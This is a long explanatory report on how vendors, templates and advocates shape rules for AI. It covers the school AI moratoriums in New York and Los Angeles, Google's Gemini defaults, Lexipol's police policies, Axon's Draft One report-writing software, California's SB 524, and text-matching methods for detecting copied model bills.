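Mayor Zohran Mamdani and his schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced New York's moratorium about a week before classes began. Los Angeles disclosed its own at the first meeting of a school board committee on AI, where parents had come to demand one. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior officials told the committee the rule was already in place, which surprised the board members as well. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes Los Angeles as acting hours after New York, but that was only the order of the announcements and isn't evidence that Los Angeles copied New York.

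The table draws on Blume, the NYC Mayor's Office announcement *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), and Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026).

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students affected | Classes for two-year-olds through 8th grade, nearly 600,000 | All grades, an estimated 378,000 |
| Who decided | The mayor and the chancellor | Senior administrators, without a board vote |
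| Length | One school year | The current school year, "until further notice" |
| Exceptions | Students with disabilities, multilingual learners and career programs | None announced |
| High schools | Five pilots and two 45-minute lessons a year about AI | Same rule as other grades |
| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI but not grade with it | May use AI on district devices |

New York also banned companion chatbots in every grade. Its pilots can include at most 50,000 high school students, and each product has its own limit. For example, students may use Quill, a reading and writing program, for no more than 15 minutes a week.

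At the mayor's press conference, his education adviser, Ailish Brady, said schools would also turn off the AI in software they already had and drop any product whose AI couldn't be turned off. The rule affected more than 38 programs, including Amira, an AI reading tutor, and products from the publisher HMH. A reporter also asked about Google's Gemini chatbot, which many students could reach through their school laptops, but Brady's answer didn't mention it. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which tools were affected days before school started.

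Los Angeles relies on a web filter, Lightspeed, that blocks any site or app categorized as an AI tool. Filters like this are less useful when the AI is a feature of ordinary software. Education Week gives the examples of Canva and PowerPoint, which can generate images and layouts, and Google Search, which summarizes results with AI by default. The district has reportedly added another company's app to block the search summaries, according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*

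### How the earlier rules came about

New York's education department had published its first AI guidance in March 2026, approving uses such as brainstorming, organizing and translation. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), written for the civic technology group BetaNYC, said this guidance "restricted nothing". That may be true for students, but it goes too far as a general claim, since Samuels said the rule against grading with AI dated from March.

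By then AI products were already in classrooms. Mamdani said schools had been operating without central guidance, and a reporter noted that earlier in the summer the city had no list of the AI products its schools used. Lincoln Restler, a city council member, said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were talking to AI programs to learn to read. He said the parents, teachers and principal at one school didn't want the software, and that "a small faction" in the education department was pushing it. His account shows that the purchase came before the policy, but not that a vendor was behind it, because he didn't explain why those officials favored the software.

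Los Angeles had allowed students aged 13 and older to use AI under supervision once they had taken a lesson on digital citizenship. The district had also commissioned a chatbot called Ed from the company AllHere. It launched Ed in March 2024 as a platform that would "boost student success" and canceled it three months later. After the cancellation, students could still use other AI tools under the age rule until 2026.

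It isn't clear who advised either district on these earlier rules, or whether any vendor did.

### Who asked for a halt

Parents in New York asked for a moratorium before the city had any guidance on AI. Haimson's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* addresses Mamdani as mayor-elect, so the petition began before he took office in January 2026. In April, parents took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall, also asking for two years. Bamberger reports in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* that they wanted him to overrule his chancellor, which he could do because New York's mayor controls the schools.

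In June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council signed a letter asking for an immediate pause. Councilwoman Alexa Avilés and education advocates had drafted it, according to a New York Daily News article that ArcaMax republished. The advocates were therefore giving allied politicians the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff call a subsidy, though they had no product to sell.

Mamdani chose one year instead of two, saying the city would use the year to judge the results and could extend the moratorium. Samuels credited conversations with teachers, families, students and researchers for the final policy.

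In Los Angeles, the rule grew out of a dispute over screens. The board voted unanimously in April to require a screen-time policy (Langreo and Prothero, 2026, *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*). It approved the policy 6–0 in June. The board president, Scott Schmerelson, took no part in the discussion or the vote because he owns Google stock, LAist reported. The June resolution set no limits on AI but created the committee to recommend some by 2027. Administrators then imposed the moratorium "in the spirit of" the screen-time vote, as Blume puts it.

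Board member Nick Melvoin didn't object to the moratorium but expressed "some discomfort" that the board hadn't authorized it. His concern was reasonable, because administrators who can impose a moratorium without a vote can presumably end it the same way. A company that wanted students back on its product would then have to persuade only a few officials, without a public hearing.

### Products that arrive switched on

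Google provides the clearest example of a vendor influencing schools through its settings. Gemini in Classroom puts the company's chatbot inside Google Classroom, the platform where many teachers post assignments. In March 2026, Google's help page for administrators, *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, listed the feature as available only to users aged 18 and over. By August, the page listed it as "ON by default for users of all ages".

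Students could see the chatbot only if the Classroom feature and at least one of two underlying services, the Gemini app or the research tool Gemini Notebook, were turned on. If a district had turned the Classroom feature off for students under 18, it stayed off.

Suppose a district had turned on Gemini Notebook in the spring so that its students could organize their reading. It would have had no reason to look for a setting to block younger students from Gemini in Classroom, because Google already blocked them. In August the new default would have put a chatbot next to the students' assignments without anyone at the district choosing this. A district that had turned on neither service would have seen no change.

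Google replied that it had announced the plan in a June blog post, giving schools time to prepare, and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. It also said the feature was grounded in teachers' course materials. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that an Ohio principal learned of the change from a news story. Ohio's deadline for districts to adopt an AI policy had passed that same summer.

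Robbie Torney of the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, said the change "defaults to adoption, rather than permission". In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney adds that Google announced a similar default a year earlier but did not follow through, so an administrator might reasonably have doubted that it would happen this time. In January, the institute had rated the school version of Gemini "high risk", partly because it treated a sixth grader and a high school senior the same way.

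Google's default was a business decision that its main competitors had not made. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school students, and administrators can turn it on only for those aged 13 and over. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students, and Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use its chatbot.

Internal Google slides describe the value of gaining users' loyalty early, which suggests one motive for changing the August default. Most companies that sell to schools probably want this too, and the slides don't show that anyone at Google changed the default for that reason. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Google says 150 million students and teachers use Classroom worldwide, but that figure includes adults and every district where Gemini stayed off.

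A default like this can also bypass a district's approval process, because the feature appears inside a product that the district approved years ago.

### Search and the price of refusing AI

Even a district that had turned Gemini off couldn't remove AI from Google Search. Common Sense Media (2026) made this point in July when it rated the search engine's AI answers an "unacceptable" risk to children. According to Torney, the features completed all 180 homework assignments the institute tried and missed signs of suicide risk. Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* confirms that students whose accounts had the search service turned off could still see AI summaries.

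On November 3, Google reversed the August default. As critics had asked, Gemini and related features would be off for school students until an administrator turned them on. Search would also be off, and schools that refused the AI tools would lose Search, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, wrote that schools "should have control over AI in their classrooms". LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026) reported that the change starts in January 2027.

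Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles committee, called this a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". She argued that the timing, soon after the two largest districts had restricted AI, was no coincidence. But Google had also faced two months of complaints about Gemini from schools everywhere, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the company was responding to New York and Los Angeles.

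The November change gives schools a proper way to turn AI off but makes it burdensome to use. A district that wants students to search the web without AI has to find another search engine or, as Los Angeles has done, buy or configure software to remove the AI. PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) reports that the district again made no formal announcement and that parents and students were surprised. It is unclear whether Google will allow this workaround after January.

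Losing Google Search might not hurt students much. Common Sense Media had already advised elementary schools to bar it, and other search engines exist. But many schools also use Google's laptops, email and classroom software, and a small district may find it easier to accept the AI than to replace one of those products.

### Free training, pilots and paid research

PBS reported on deals in which Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM would provide free AI resources to California schools and universities. The four companies would work with the state's community colleges to train teachers, and the colleges' students would get special versions of Google's AI tools. In return, the companies could gain millions of new users. Teachers need training, and this training may well be good, but a teacher trained by Google will probably learn on Gemini. PBS's report doesn't show that these deals led Los Angeles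 schools to change any rule.

Vendor-funded research can work in a similar way. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, except for research "sponsored by the very corporations that stand to profit", but Axios describes the wider research as mixed. Some studies found that personalized AI tutors improve learning, while others linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Company funding doesn't make a study wrong, but companies have the most reason to pay for studies, and a product with no study can look worse to a district than one with a biased study.

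New York's moratorium left some room for vendor influence. The makers of the five pilot products, including Intel and Brisk Teaching, will finish the year with experience in the country's largest district that their competitors won't have. The city says it chose the products for their safety, privacy and focus on teacher-led instruction.

The city has also created a Technology in Schools Coalition to assess the moratorium and recommend what should follow. The announcement lists students, educators, parents, officials, advocates, unions and experts as members. It doesn't list companies, but it quotes Julie Samuels, head of the industry group Tech:NYC, as proud to serve on the city's task force, apparently the same body. She wants high school students to have more than an hour a week with AI career tools. The industry has a legitimate interest in the outcome, and her public role makes this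 arrangement much more open than a default setting that changes over the summer.

### Whether school templates offered "not yet"

Most of the templates school boards were using didn't include the option of a pause. TeachAI's toolkit advises against broad bans, and the Student-First policy, which does leave the choice open, appeared only in late 2026. A board that started from one of the earlier templates could write strict rules for choosing a chatbot, but it would have had to come up with the idea of going without one this year on its own.

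Parents and advocacy groups put that decision on the agenda. In April 2026 campaigners called for a five-year pause, the same length Fairplay used in its model moratorium in July. New York parents asked for a two-year pause and got one year. Axios reported that candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year pause. If these campaigns had all copied one text, they would probably have asked for the same length of pause, so the idea seems to have spread faster than any particular wording.

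The two districts that acted first could also manage without a template. New York has a chancellor's staff, mayoral control and enough students to give a publisher good reason to turn off its AI when asked. Los Angeles could pay for the software its screen-time policy needed, which the district expected to cost $1 million a year. A district with 2,000 students has none of these advantages, so having existing texts for a pause to draw on matters a good deal to it. New York's rule may also become a source. Robert Carroll, who chairs the State Assembly's committee on education technology, has introduced similar statewide legislation.

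### Objections to a halt

The most practical objection is that students will use AI at home anyway. When a reporter raised this, Samuels said the policy aims to limit AI use in schools and that the city would help teachers deal with its use outside them. Los Angeles has no rule for students' own devices, although its filter still works when a student signs in to a district account. A student in either city can therefore still use a phone at home to have a chatbot write an essay.

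Michael Martin, the Ohio principal, made a related point to Jiang. Nearly all of his students already had AI on their phones, he said, so what matters is "who is learning to use AI". On this view, a halt removes the one place where an adult might teach students to use it well. New York's response for high schools is 90 minutes of lessons a year, plus the pilots. If the system has about 300,000 high school students, the pilots can reach at most one in six.

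Unequal access is a harder problem. During a moratorium, students whose parents pay for a good AI tutor keep it, while students who rely on school laptops lose whatever AI tools the school provided. How much this matters depends on whether the school's software was teaching students or doing their homework for them. New York's exceptions reduce the harm for some of the students with the most to lose, because students with disabilities can keep assistive technology, such as software for typing with their eyes, and multilingual students can keep translation tools. Los Angeles hasn't announced similar exceptions, and its filter blocks whole categories.

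Both districts also let teachers keep using AI, as *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* points out. This is consistent if the worry is about children's thinking. The policy does less to protect privacy, because teachers can paste students' work into a chatbot too, although New York requires teachers' tools to meet its safety standards.

New York has promised to base its next decisions on evidence, but the way it halted AI use will make that evidence hard to collect. Every student through eighth grade stopped at once, so the city has no similar group of its own students still using AI for comparison. Students in the high school pilots are older and use AI only briefly. At 15 minutes a week, a student would spend about nine hours with Quill in a 36-week year, which is unlikely to change test scores enough to measure. The city could have learned more by ending the use of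 some products in half its schools first, though it would have had to explain to parents at the other schools why their children were still using them.

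## Police departments that buy or borrow their policies

Small police departments are as short-staffed as small school districts, and they can buy their policies from Lexipol, a private company founded in California in 2003. Its manuals cover subjects from deadly force to sick leave, and now generative AI. Lexipol's main product is the policy itself, so its interests differ from those of Workday, which wrote a bill about the kind of software Workday sells.

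Lexipol's business grew out of a 1959 California law that protected police agencies from some lawsuits over car chases if they had a written pursuit policy. Bruce Praet, a former officer who defended police departments in court, wrote such a policy for his clients in the late 1990s. He then helped write a complete manual, based on the Fullerton police manual, and later co-founded Lexipol.

### What the records from 200 departments showed

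Ingrid Eagly and Joanna Schwartz, law professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, were the first scholars to study Lexipol closely. For *Lexipol: The Privatization of Police Policymaking* (Eagly and Schwartz, 2018), they asked California's 200 largest police and sheriff's departments for their manuals and their contracts and correspondence with the company. They found that 174 received Lexipol's services and 166 of those used its manual. Among departments with fewer than 100 officers, 95% subscribed, compared with 20% of those with 1,000 or more.

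Price explains much of this difference. Lexipol charged a sheriff's office with 50 deputies $8,600 for the first year. The company estimated in a sales pitch that an officer who maintains a manual costs a department about $100,000 a year and spends 50% to 80% of their time on it. By those figures, a small department would save more than $40,000. The figures are the seller's, but the subscription would still be cheaper if the true cost of maintaining a manual in-house were half as high. Some departments paid nothing because their city's insurer gave them the manual.

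Lexipol also marketed its manuals as protection against lawsuits. It told departments that Oregon agencies that had "fully adopted" its policies had 45% fewer litigated claims than those that hadn't, but it gave Eagly and Schwartz no data to support this. Departments organized enough to adopt a whole manual may have had fewer lawsuits anyway.

The study found several reasons to expect that departments changed little of Lexipol's text, though it didn't measure how much they changed. When a department accepted an update, the new wording automatically replaced the old section, including any local edits. Lexipol labeled each policy as required by law, a best practice or discretionary, but none of the departments had received material from the company explaining the evidence for a policy or the alternatives to it. A sergeant in Irvine asked Lexipol where its definition of force came from and why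 its policy on lethal force used the word "imminent". A representative replied that both followed federal guidelines.

Lexipol's copyright notice appears on every page of a subscriber's manual, including pages the department has rewritten. The city of Orange told Eagly and Schwartz that it had revised many of its policies since 2004 but had kept the notice to avoid a dispute. The notice is therefore poor evidence that a department copied a particular page. Lexipol argues that it would lose its business if it didn't defend its copyright, but enforcing it also stops departments that don't subscribe from borrowing a good clause, as departments traditionally did from each other's manuals.

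### What the manuals left out

Eagly and Schwartz (2022) documented in *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform* that Lexipol's use-of-force policy omitted several reforms that many policing experts recommend. The policy didn't require officers to try to calm a situation before using force or flatly ban chokeholds or shooting into cars. It also had no scale requiring officers to use the least force that would work.

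Praet defended this approach as a way to avoid liability. He advised departments to be careful with the word "shall", because a plaintiff's lawyer could use it to show that an officer had broken the policy. He told The Appeal that agencies shouldn't adopt rules stricter than the Supreme Court's standard, which requires force to be "objectively reasonable". Schwartz answered that Lexipol had put avoiding lawsuits ahead of what many experts consider good policy for reducing police killings.

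Departments have good reason to want fewer lawsuits, and a rule that prevents lawsuits sometimes prevents injuries too. But a vague rule can reduce a department's legal risk without making anyone safer. Residents had few opportunities to object to such a rule, because the chief adopts the manual, and Eagly and Schwartz knew of no California department that had put Lexipol's policies through the state's open-meeting process. Lexipol disclaims responsibility for its content in its contracts, so the city or county pays if a court finds a policy unlawful.

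Eagly and Schwartz didn't compare Lexipol's policies with those departments write themselves. They accepted that many small departments probably have a more complete and current manual with Lexipol than they would have produced alone.

By 2022 Lexipol wrote policies and training for more than 3,500 law enforcement agencies, about a fifth of the national total. Lexipol (2026) reports more than 12,000 customer agencies, but that figure includes buyers of its training and wellness products, and the company also sells to fire departments. The Policing Project, a research center at New York University, surveyed cities and found that a quarter of those that posted their manuals online had bought much or all of the text from Lexipol.

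### Lexipol's policy on generative AI

Lexipol's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024) is a policy for a fictional "Anytown Police Department". The chief appoints an AI coordinator to evaluate and audit generative AI systems, and must approve each system before anyone uses it. Officers may not rely on AI as the sole basis for analyzing the facts of a case. They "should" check what it produces and state in the final document that they used it.

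The policy excludes AI in facial recognition, voice recognition or redaction software "or similar applications". A policy on generative AI can reasonably leave facial recognition to a separate rule, but a department that adopts only this policy has no AI rule for a technology that can lead to an arrest.

Unlike most of the school templates, Lexipol's allows for a department that doesn't want AI. In notes at the end, Lexipol tells such a department to delete the section on permitted use or replace it with a ban. It also recommends that departments change the list of prohibited uses only to add to it, which protects some of the strictest clauses from being weakened locally. Lexipol tells departments to delete the notes before issuing the policy, so officers who read it don't see this advice.

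The policy has no specific rule for police reports, and it doesn't address whether a department must keep the original AI-written text after an officer edits it. It leaves the coordinator to develop procedures for releasing AI records under the *Brady* rule, which requires prosecutors to give the defense evidence that favors the accused.

At least four agencies have adopted some version of the policy. San Diego Community College District PD's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* repeats Lexipol's definition and statement of benefits, with the agency's name filled in. Utah Motor Vehicle Enforcement Division's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) is also nearly identical to Lexipol's, but it cites a state law requiring any final document made with AI to carry a disclaimer and a certification that the author has read it and reviewed it for accuracy. The law makes compulsory what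 Lexipol's version only recommends.

Fargo made the same change on its own. Fargo Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) replaced "should" with "shall" before the list of checks, the word Praet had warned departments about. Fargo also banned AI for writing applications for promotion, and it let officers use public AI tools without approval for general drafting that involves no confidential information. But it kept Lexipol's ban on entering work-related data into unapproved public tools. The two rules arguably conflict when an officer uses a public chatbot to edit a memo about parking spaces, because the memo is work-related even though it isn't confidential.

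The Bozeman, Montana, police department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) still has Lexipol's copyright notice, although the department rewrote much of the text. The department exempted AI built into other tools, such as Google Search. It also removed the section that creates an AI coordinator but kept the one that makes "the AI coordinator" responsible for training. A department can change much of a bought policy, but someone has to reread the whole text afterward.

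### How Draft One writes a police report

Bozeman's policy names Draft One as an example of generative AI. Axon, which also makes body cameras and Taser weapons, sells Draft One to police departments as a way to save time on paperwork. EFF (2025) investigated Draft One using police records, department policies and Axon's manuals.

The software uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the dialogue in an officer's body camera audio into a narrative. It doesn't process the video, so it leaves bracketed gaps for details that the officer saw. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that she has reviewed it, and copies the text into the department's report system. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* describes a more recent version, in which the officer also chooses a length of about 200 to 800 words and can dictate extra details to include.

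When EFF investigated, the software's original draft disappeared as soon as the officer closed the window. Suppose an officer questions a man about a stolen bicycle, and he says "yeah" several times to show that he is listening. The draft might state that he admitted taking it, and a tired officer might sign the report without correcting the error. A defense lawyer could play the recording to dispute the sentence. But without the draft, the lawyer couldn't tell whether the officer also took the man's words as an admission or overlooked the software's mistake.

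An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company doesn't store the drafts its software writes "by design", adding that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every draft she types. But here the software writes the draft, and the differences between it and the officer's final version are the best evidence of whether she checked it.

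Draft One also affects an older dispute over whether officers should watch body-camera video before giving their account of an incident. Supporters think the recording helps officers remember accurately, while the ACLU warns that it lets a dishonest officer fit a story to the evidence. When Eagly and Schwartz wrote in 2018, Lexipol's policy allowed officers to watch first, while the policies of Oakland, San Francisco and several other cities did not. An officer who uses Draft One starts from an account the software generated from the recording. Buying the software could therefore cause a city to lose much of the benefit of its rule against watching the video, even if the rule stays in place.

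Bozeman's policy requires officers who use AI to sign a statement that the report accurately represents "my recollection of the reported events", although the AI draft may have shaped that recollection. The statement begins "I acknowledge this report was generated", words that also appear in a disclosure line that other departments use with Axon's Draft One. Bozeman may have adapted Axon's wording. If so, one page under Lexipol's copyright contains text from both companies and the department.

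### When a setting is the policy

At launch, Draft One by default wrote reports only on minor incidents, according to Axon's announcement in Police Magazine. The default excluded felonies and any incident involving an arrest. Departments could expand the list, and the software would enforce the limits they chose.

Suppose a department of 30 officers adopts Lexipol's AI policy unchanged and buys Axon's Draft One. The policy doesn't distinguish between minor and serious incidents, so Axon's default setting is the department's only rule against using AI for felony reports. An administrator who changes that setting changes the department's policy without amending its manual, so residents who read the manual wouldn't see the change.

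A software setting can also be stricter than a written rule, because officers may forget a clause in a manual of several hundred pages, while software applies a limit automatically. Axon's default is more cautious than Lexipol's template in this respect. However, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

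Another setting tests whether officers read their drafts. Departments can have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, for the officer to find and remove. Axon's chief executive acknowledged "not-great feedback" from departments about this option, according to ACLU (2024). A department may turn it off because it finds the option annoying, but it then loses one of the few ways to catch an officer who signs drafts without reading them.

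The choice with the clearest effect is whether to require a line in each report stating that the officer used Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires the line. When EFF asked for its AI-assisted reports, staff searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, don't require it, and they told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of such reports. Without the line, a researcher, a judge or the department's own chief couldn't find them either.

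Axon could find Draft One reports even when the Frederick police department couldn't. When a journalist asked the department for these reports in 2024, an Axon representative first said there was no filter for them. The company then wrote that it tracked the reports internally and exported the data itself. After receiving a public records request about AI-generated reports, an administrator at the department emailed Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

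Axon has since made the records easier to search. Another edition of its *Draft One User Guide* lists a report on Draft One usage among the new features. The report helps departments check on their officers, but it can't show by itself what an officer changed in a draft.

Responding to critics, Frederick spokesperson Renae Lehr told Westword (2025) that reporting officers "thoroughly reviewed and edited" the drafts for accuracy. This may well be true, but the department couldn't demonstrate it without the original drafts. In its product brochure, *Draft One*, Axon similarly promises safeguards that help ensure an officer reviews and approves every report. Departments that use the software also report saving time, though EFF found mixed evidence for this.

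### Prosecutors object

The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative written with the help of AI. In its memo, the office expressed "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" and hoped that such reports would become reliable in the near future. The office doesn't run the county's police departments, which choose their own software, but they have little reason to write reports that prosecutors won't use.

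The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, made a smaller request, asking police to disclose any use of Draft One in each report. Police in Campbell, a city in the county, started using Draft One before Axon had finished the disclosure feature. The department could still have told officers to type a disclosure themselves. EFF doesn't report whether it did, but it obtained an email in which the records supervisor warned staff that report narratives might look different and asked to be told about any comments from the district attorney's office.

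### State laws on AI-written reports

California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 10, 2025, took the decisions about disclosure and drafts away from both the departments and Axon. *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, an article on the Lexipol-owned news site Gov1, cited the broadcaster KQED in describing California as the first state to require such disclosure. But Utah's motor vehicle division had already cited Utah's own requirement in a policy dated June 2025.

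Under SB 524, a report must name each AI program that the officer used and state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part". The officer must sign to verify the facts. The department must keep the first draft as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who created the report and which recordings the software used. According to EFF, the law also bars vendors from selling or sharing the information that police give the software.

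Supporters of AI drafting said it could save time and that officers still review the result, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association responded, in a press release from the bill's author, that police narratives too often become "the default truth". An error that an officer misses can therefore affect a defendant throughout the case.

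While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One couldn't comply because Axon had designed it not to keep drafts. The contents page of one version of Axon's manual now lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", so the company appears to have added a way to keep them. The listing doesn't show whether Draft One keeps drafts by default or whether departments outside California can use the feature. But one state's law seems to have led Axon to change a design choice it had defended as a benefit to its customers.

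SB 524 may leave a gap where an officer generates more than one draft. The law's retention requirement covers "the first draft created", but officers can discard a draft, according to Axon's guide. If an officer discards the first version and edits the second, the department could keep the first and have no record of the text the officer corrected. Keeping every version would solve this, but departments would have more records to store and search.

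Utah's requirement is narrower. The motor vehicle division's policy includes the disclaimer and the certification but does not require drafts to be kept. A reader of a Utah report would know that an officer had used AI, but not which sentences the AI had written.

### Sample policies from Axon

Axon also offers a free sample policy on its resource page. It covers body cameras, in-car cameras and Axon Respond, which lets a department see information from officers' cameras as an incident unfolds. Departments can edit the document directly. Axon advises them to define who can access live data and what happens to anyone who misuses it.

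This advice is sensible and a reasonable starting point for a department without a lawyer. But Axon is drafting the rules for live access while also wanting departments to buy it. Axon states that agencies are "solely responsible" for their policies and that it has no authority to set them. Lexipol's contracts contain similar statements. The page doesn't name any department that adopted the sample, so the sample's influence is unknown.

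Vendors can also reach police through Lexipol's media business. In 2019 Lexipol bought Police1, a news site for officers, according to Lexipol's *About Us*. Police1's *What every agency needs in place before deploying generative AI* offers police leaders a commercially sponsored checklist on policy, training and oversight. It warns that AI is arriving "faster than most agencies can write policy". That concern is reasonable, and it also gives agencies a good reason to buy a policy from Lexipol.

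Axon is developing a feature that would leave even less for a department to write down. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* explains that officers in a department often make the same edits to Draft One's text, and that the software will learn these preferences and apply them to future drafts. The plan covers style, formatting and preferred terms. Most of these changes are harmless, such as how a department formats the time of day. But the choice of terms can matter more, because calling someone a "suspect" instead of a "witness" can affect how a prosecutor reads the case. If officers habitually choose the harsher word, the software could make it the department's standard wording without the chief's approval.

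## How copied text and hidden authorship are detected

Lexipol prints its copyright notice on every page of a police manual, so residents can see where the text came from. Most templates carry no such label. Investigators who suspect that a vendor wrote part of a public rule can compare its wording with the vendor's own texts and look for records of who sent a draft to whom.

Pham and colleagues, researchers at the ACLU and Brown University, compared the wording of 1,804 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with that of three model bills: Workday's draft, the Lawyers' Committee's Online Civil Rights Act and ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act.

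### How the ACLU and Brown study matched bills

To identify bills about AI, the team first used software to count how often about 50 terms appeared, such as "facial recognition" and "language model". This excluded bills that touch on AI only in passing, such as an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once. The team also left out about 89 budget bills, because they cover so many subjects, and Puerto Rico's bills, because the software handles only English. But budget laws can include AI rules, as Ohio's did when it required every school district to adopt an AI policy.

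The comparison itself had four steps:

1. The software split each text into sentences and kept those with at least ten words.
2. It searched each bill for the closest match to each sentence of the model and scored the pair from 0% to 100%. The score falls with every insertion or deletion needed to turn one text into the other.
3. It counted a sentence as a match if the score reached 80%.
4. It flagged the bill as "highly similar" if at least ten of the model's sentences matched.

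The software used a "partial" score, which compares the shorter text with the best-fitting part of the longer one. A copied sentence therefore still counts even if a drafter has put it inside a longer sentence. Requiring ten matches protects against coincidence, since any two bills on the same subject may share a sentence or two.

| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | Similar bills, 2024 | Similar bills, January to mid-April 2025 |
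|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or about 1.4%, resembled one of the three models. That is close to the share of copies in the newspapers' 2019 count, which used more than 2,100 models. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because ten sentences are a smaller part of a longer model, and the Lawyers' Committee's text is the longest.

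Pham and colleagues confirmed the match for five of the six bills that Recorded Future News had matched with Workday's draft. They added Oklahoma's HB 3835 (the Ethical Artificial Intelligence Act) and dropped Connecticut's SB 2, which fell below their threshold.

Two features of the method could explain the missing Connecticut bill. The team compared only the latest version of each bill, so amendments may have removed wording that reporters saw in February 2024. The software also shortened any bill of more than 5,000 words to its opening and the passages around its AI terms. This kept 23% of the words on average, so it could easily have cut a copied passage.

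Matches with Workday's draft fell from five to one. The data cover only part of 2025, but that can't fully explain the drop, because matches with the Lawyers' Committee's model rose in the same months. Besides the press coverage and opposition that Pham and colleagues mention, a likely reason is that many legislators were by then copying Colorado's 2024 law, which wasn't among the three texts compared. A legislator who switched from Workday's wording to Colorado's would have dropped out of the count. With numbers this small, two or three bills would be enough to change the trend.

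The software can also show which parts of a model bill a legislature left out. When the team plotted the congressional AI Civil Rights Act against the Lawyers' Committee's model bill, sentence by sentence, the matches formed an almost unbroken diagonal line. The one clear gap was the model's data security section, which the sponsors hadn't used.

### One clause scored by hand

The scoring method is easy to try on a simplified version of the definition in Workday's draft:

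*software that a company has developed and marketed to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision*

This clause has 18 words. If a legislature replaces "the controlling" with "a substantial", that takes two deletions and two insertions, or four changes. The two versions have 36 words in total, so the score is 1 − 4/36, or about 89%. The study's software counts characters instead of words, which gives about 90%.

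The new clause easily counts as a match by either measure. But the law now covers far more employers, including many whose recruiters make the final choice from a software-ranked list.

Now suppose that a drafter keeps Workday's idea and changes the words:

*any program sold on the basis that its output will effectively determine who gets a job or loan*

For jobs and loans, this clause has nearly the same legal effect as the original. Both clauses have 18 words, but at most two words ("that" and "a") match in the same order. Turning one clause into the other takes 16 deletions and 16 insertions, so the score is 1 − 32/36, or about 11%. Comparing characters instead of words would give a higher score, because any two English sentences share many letters, but still well below 80%.

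Similarity scores can therefore produce both false alarms and misses. The first clause is a false alarm for anyone who takes a match as proof that the vendor got the rule it wanted. The two texts are probably related, but the score doesn't show that the new words reverse the outcome for many employers. The second clause is a miss, because the vendor would get its rule and the software would find no match.

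A threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also have matched thousands of unrelated sentences. The score is more useful for finding pairs of nearly identical sentences, so that someone can then read the few words that differ, which may reflect a negotiated change.

### Finding copied passages in long bills

Sentence scores work well when a bill follows a model from start to finish, but a lobbyist may supply only one page of a 900-page bill. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, presented in 2016, was designed for that problem and searched more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model texts for shared passages.

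LID uses local alignment, a method biologists developed to find matching stretches of DNA. The software lines up two texts word by word, adding 2 points for each match and subtracting 1 for each mismatch or gap. It then looks for the pair of passages with the highest total.

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Alaska and North Carolina. Alaska's bill includes the words "adding new sections to read: article 6. compact for a balanced budget", and North Carolina's has "adding a new article to read: article 80. compact for a balanced budget". The last five words match exactly and would score 10 under LID's rules. If LID allows one gap (for the extra "a") and two mismatches ("sections" against "article", and 6 against 80), it can extend the passage back to "adding". The longer passage has ten matching words, which score 20, minus 3 for the gap and mismatches.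 LID selects this passage because its total of 17 is higher.

This method takes word order into account. Many simpler tools compare only which words two documents contain, so they can't distinguish "I kicked the ball" from "kicked the I ball".

The developers estimated that comparing every pair of documents by local alignment could have taken thousands of years, so LID first runs a quick search for the 100 most similar documents and aligns only those. Its best match for a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill was a 2012 bill from Louisiana, and most of the differences were formatting and misspellings such as "neurodeveolopmental".

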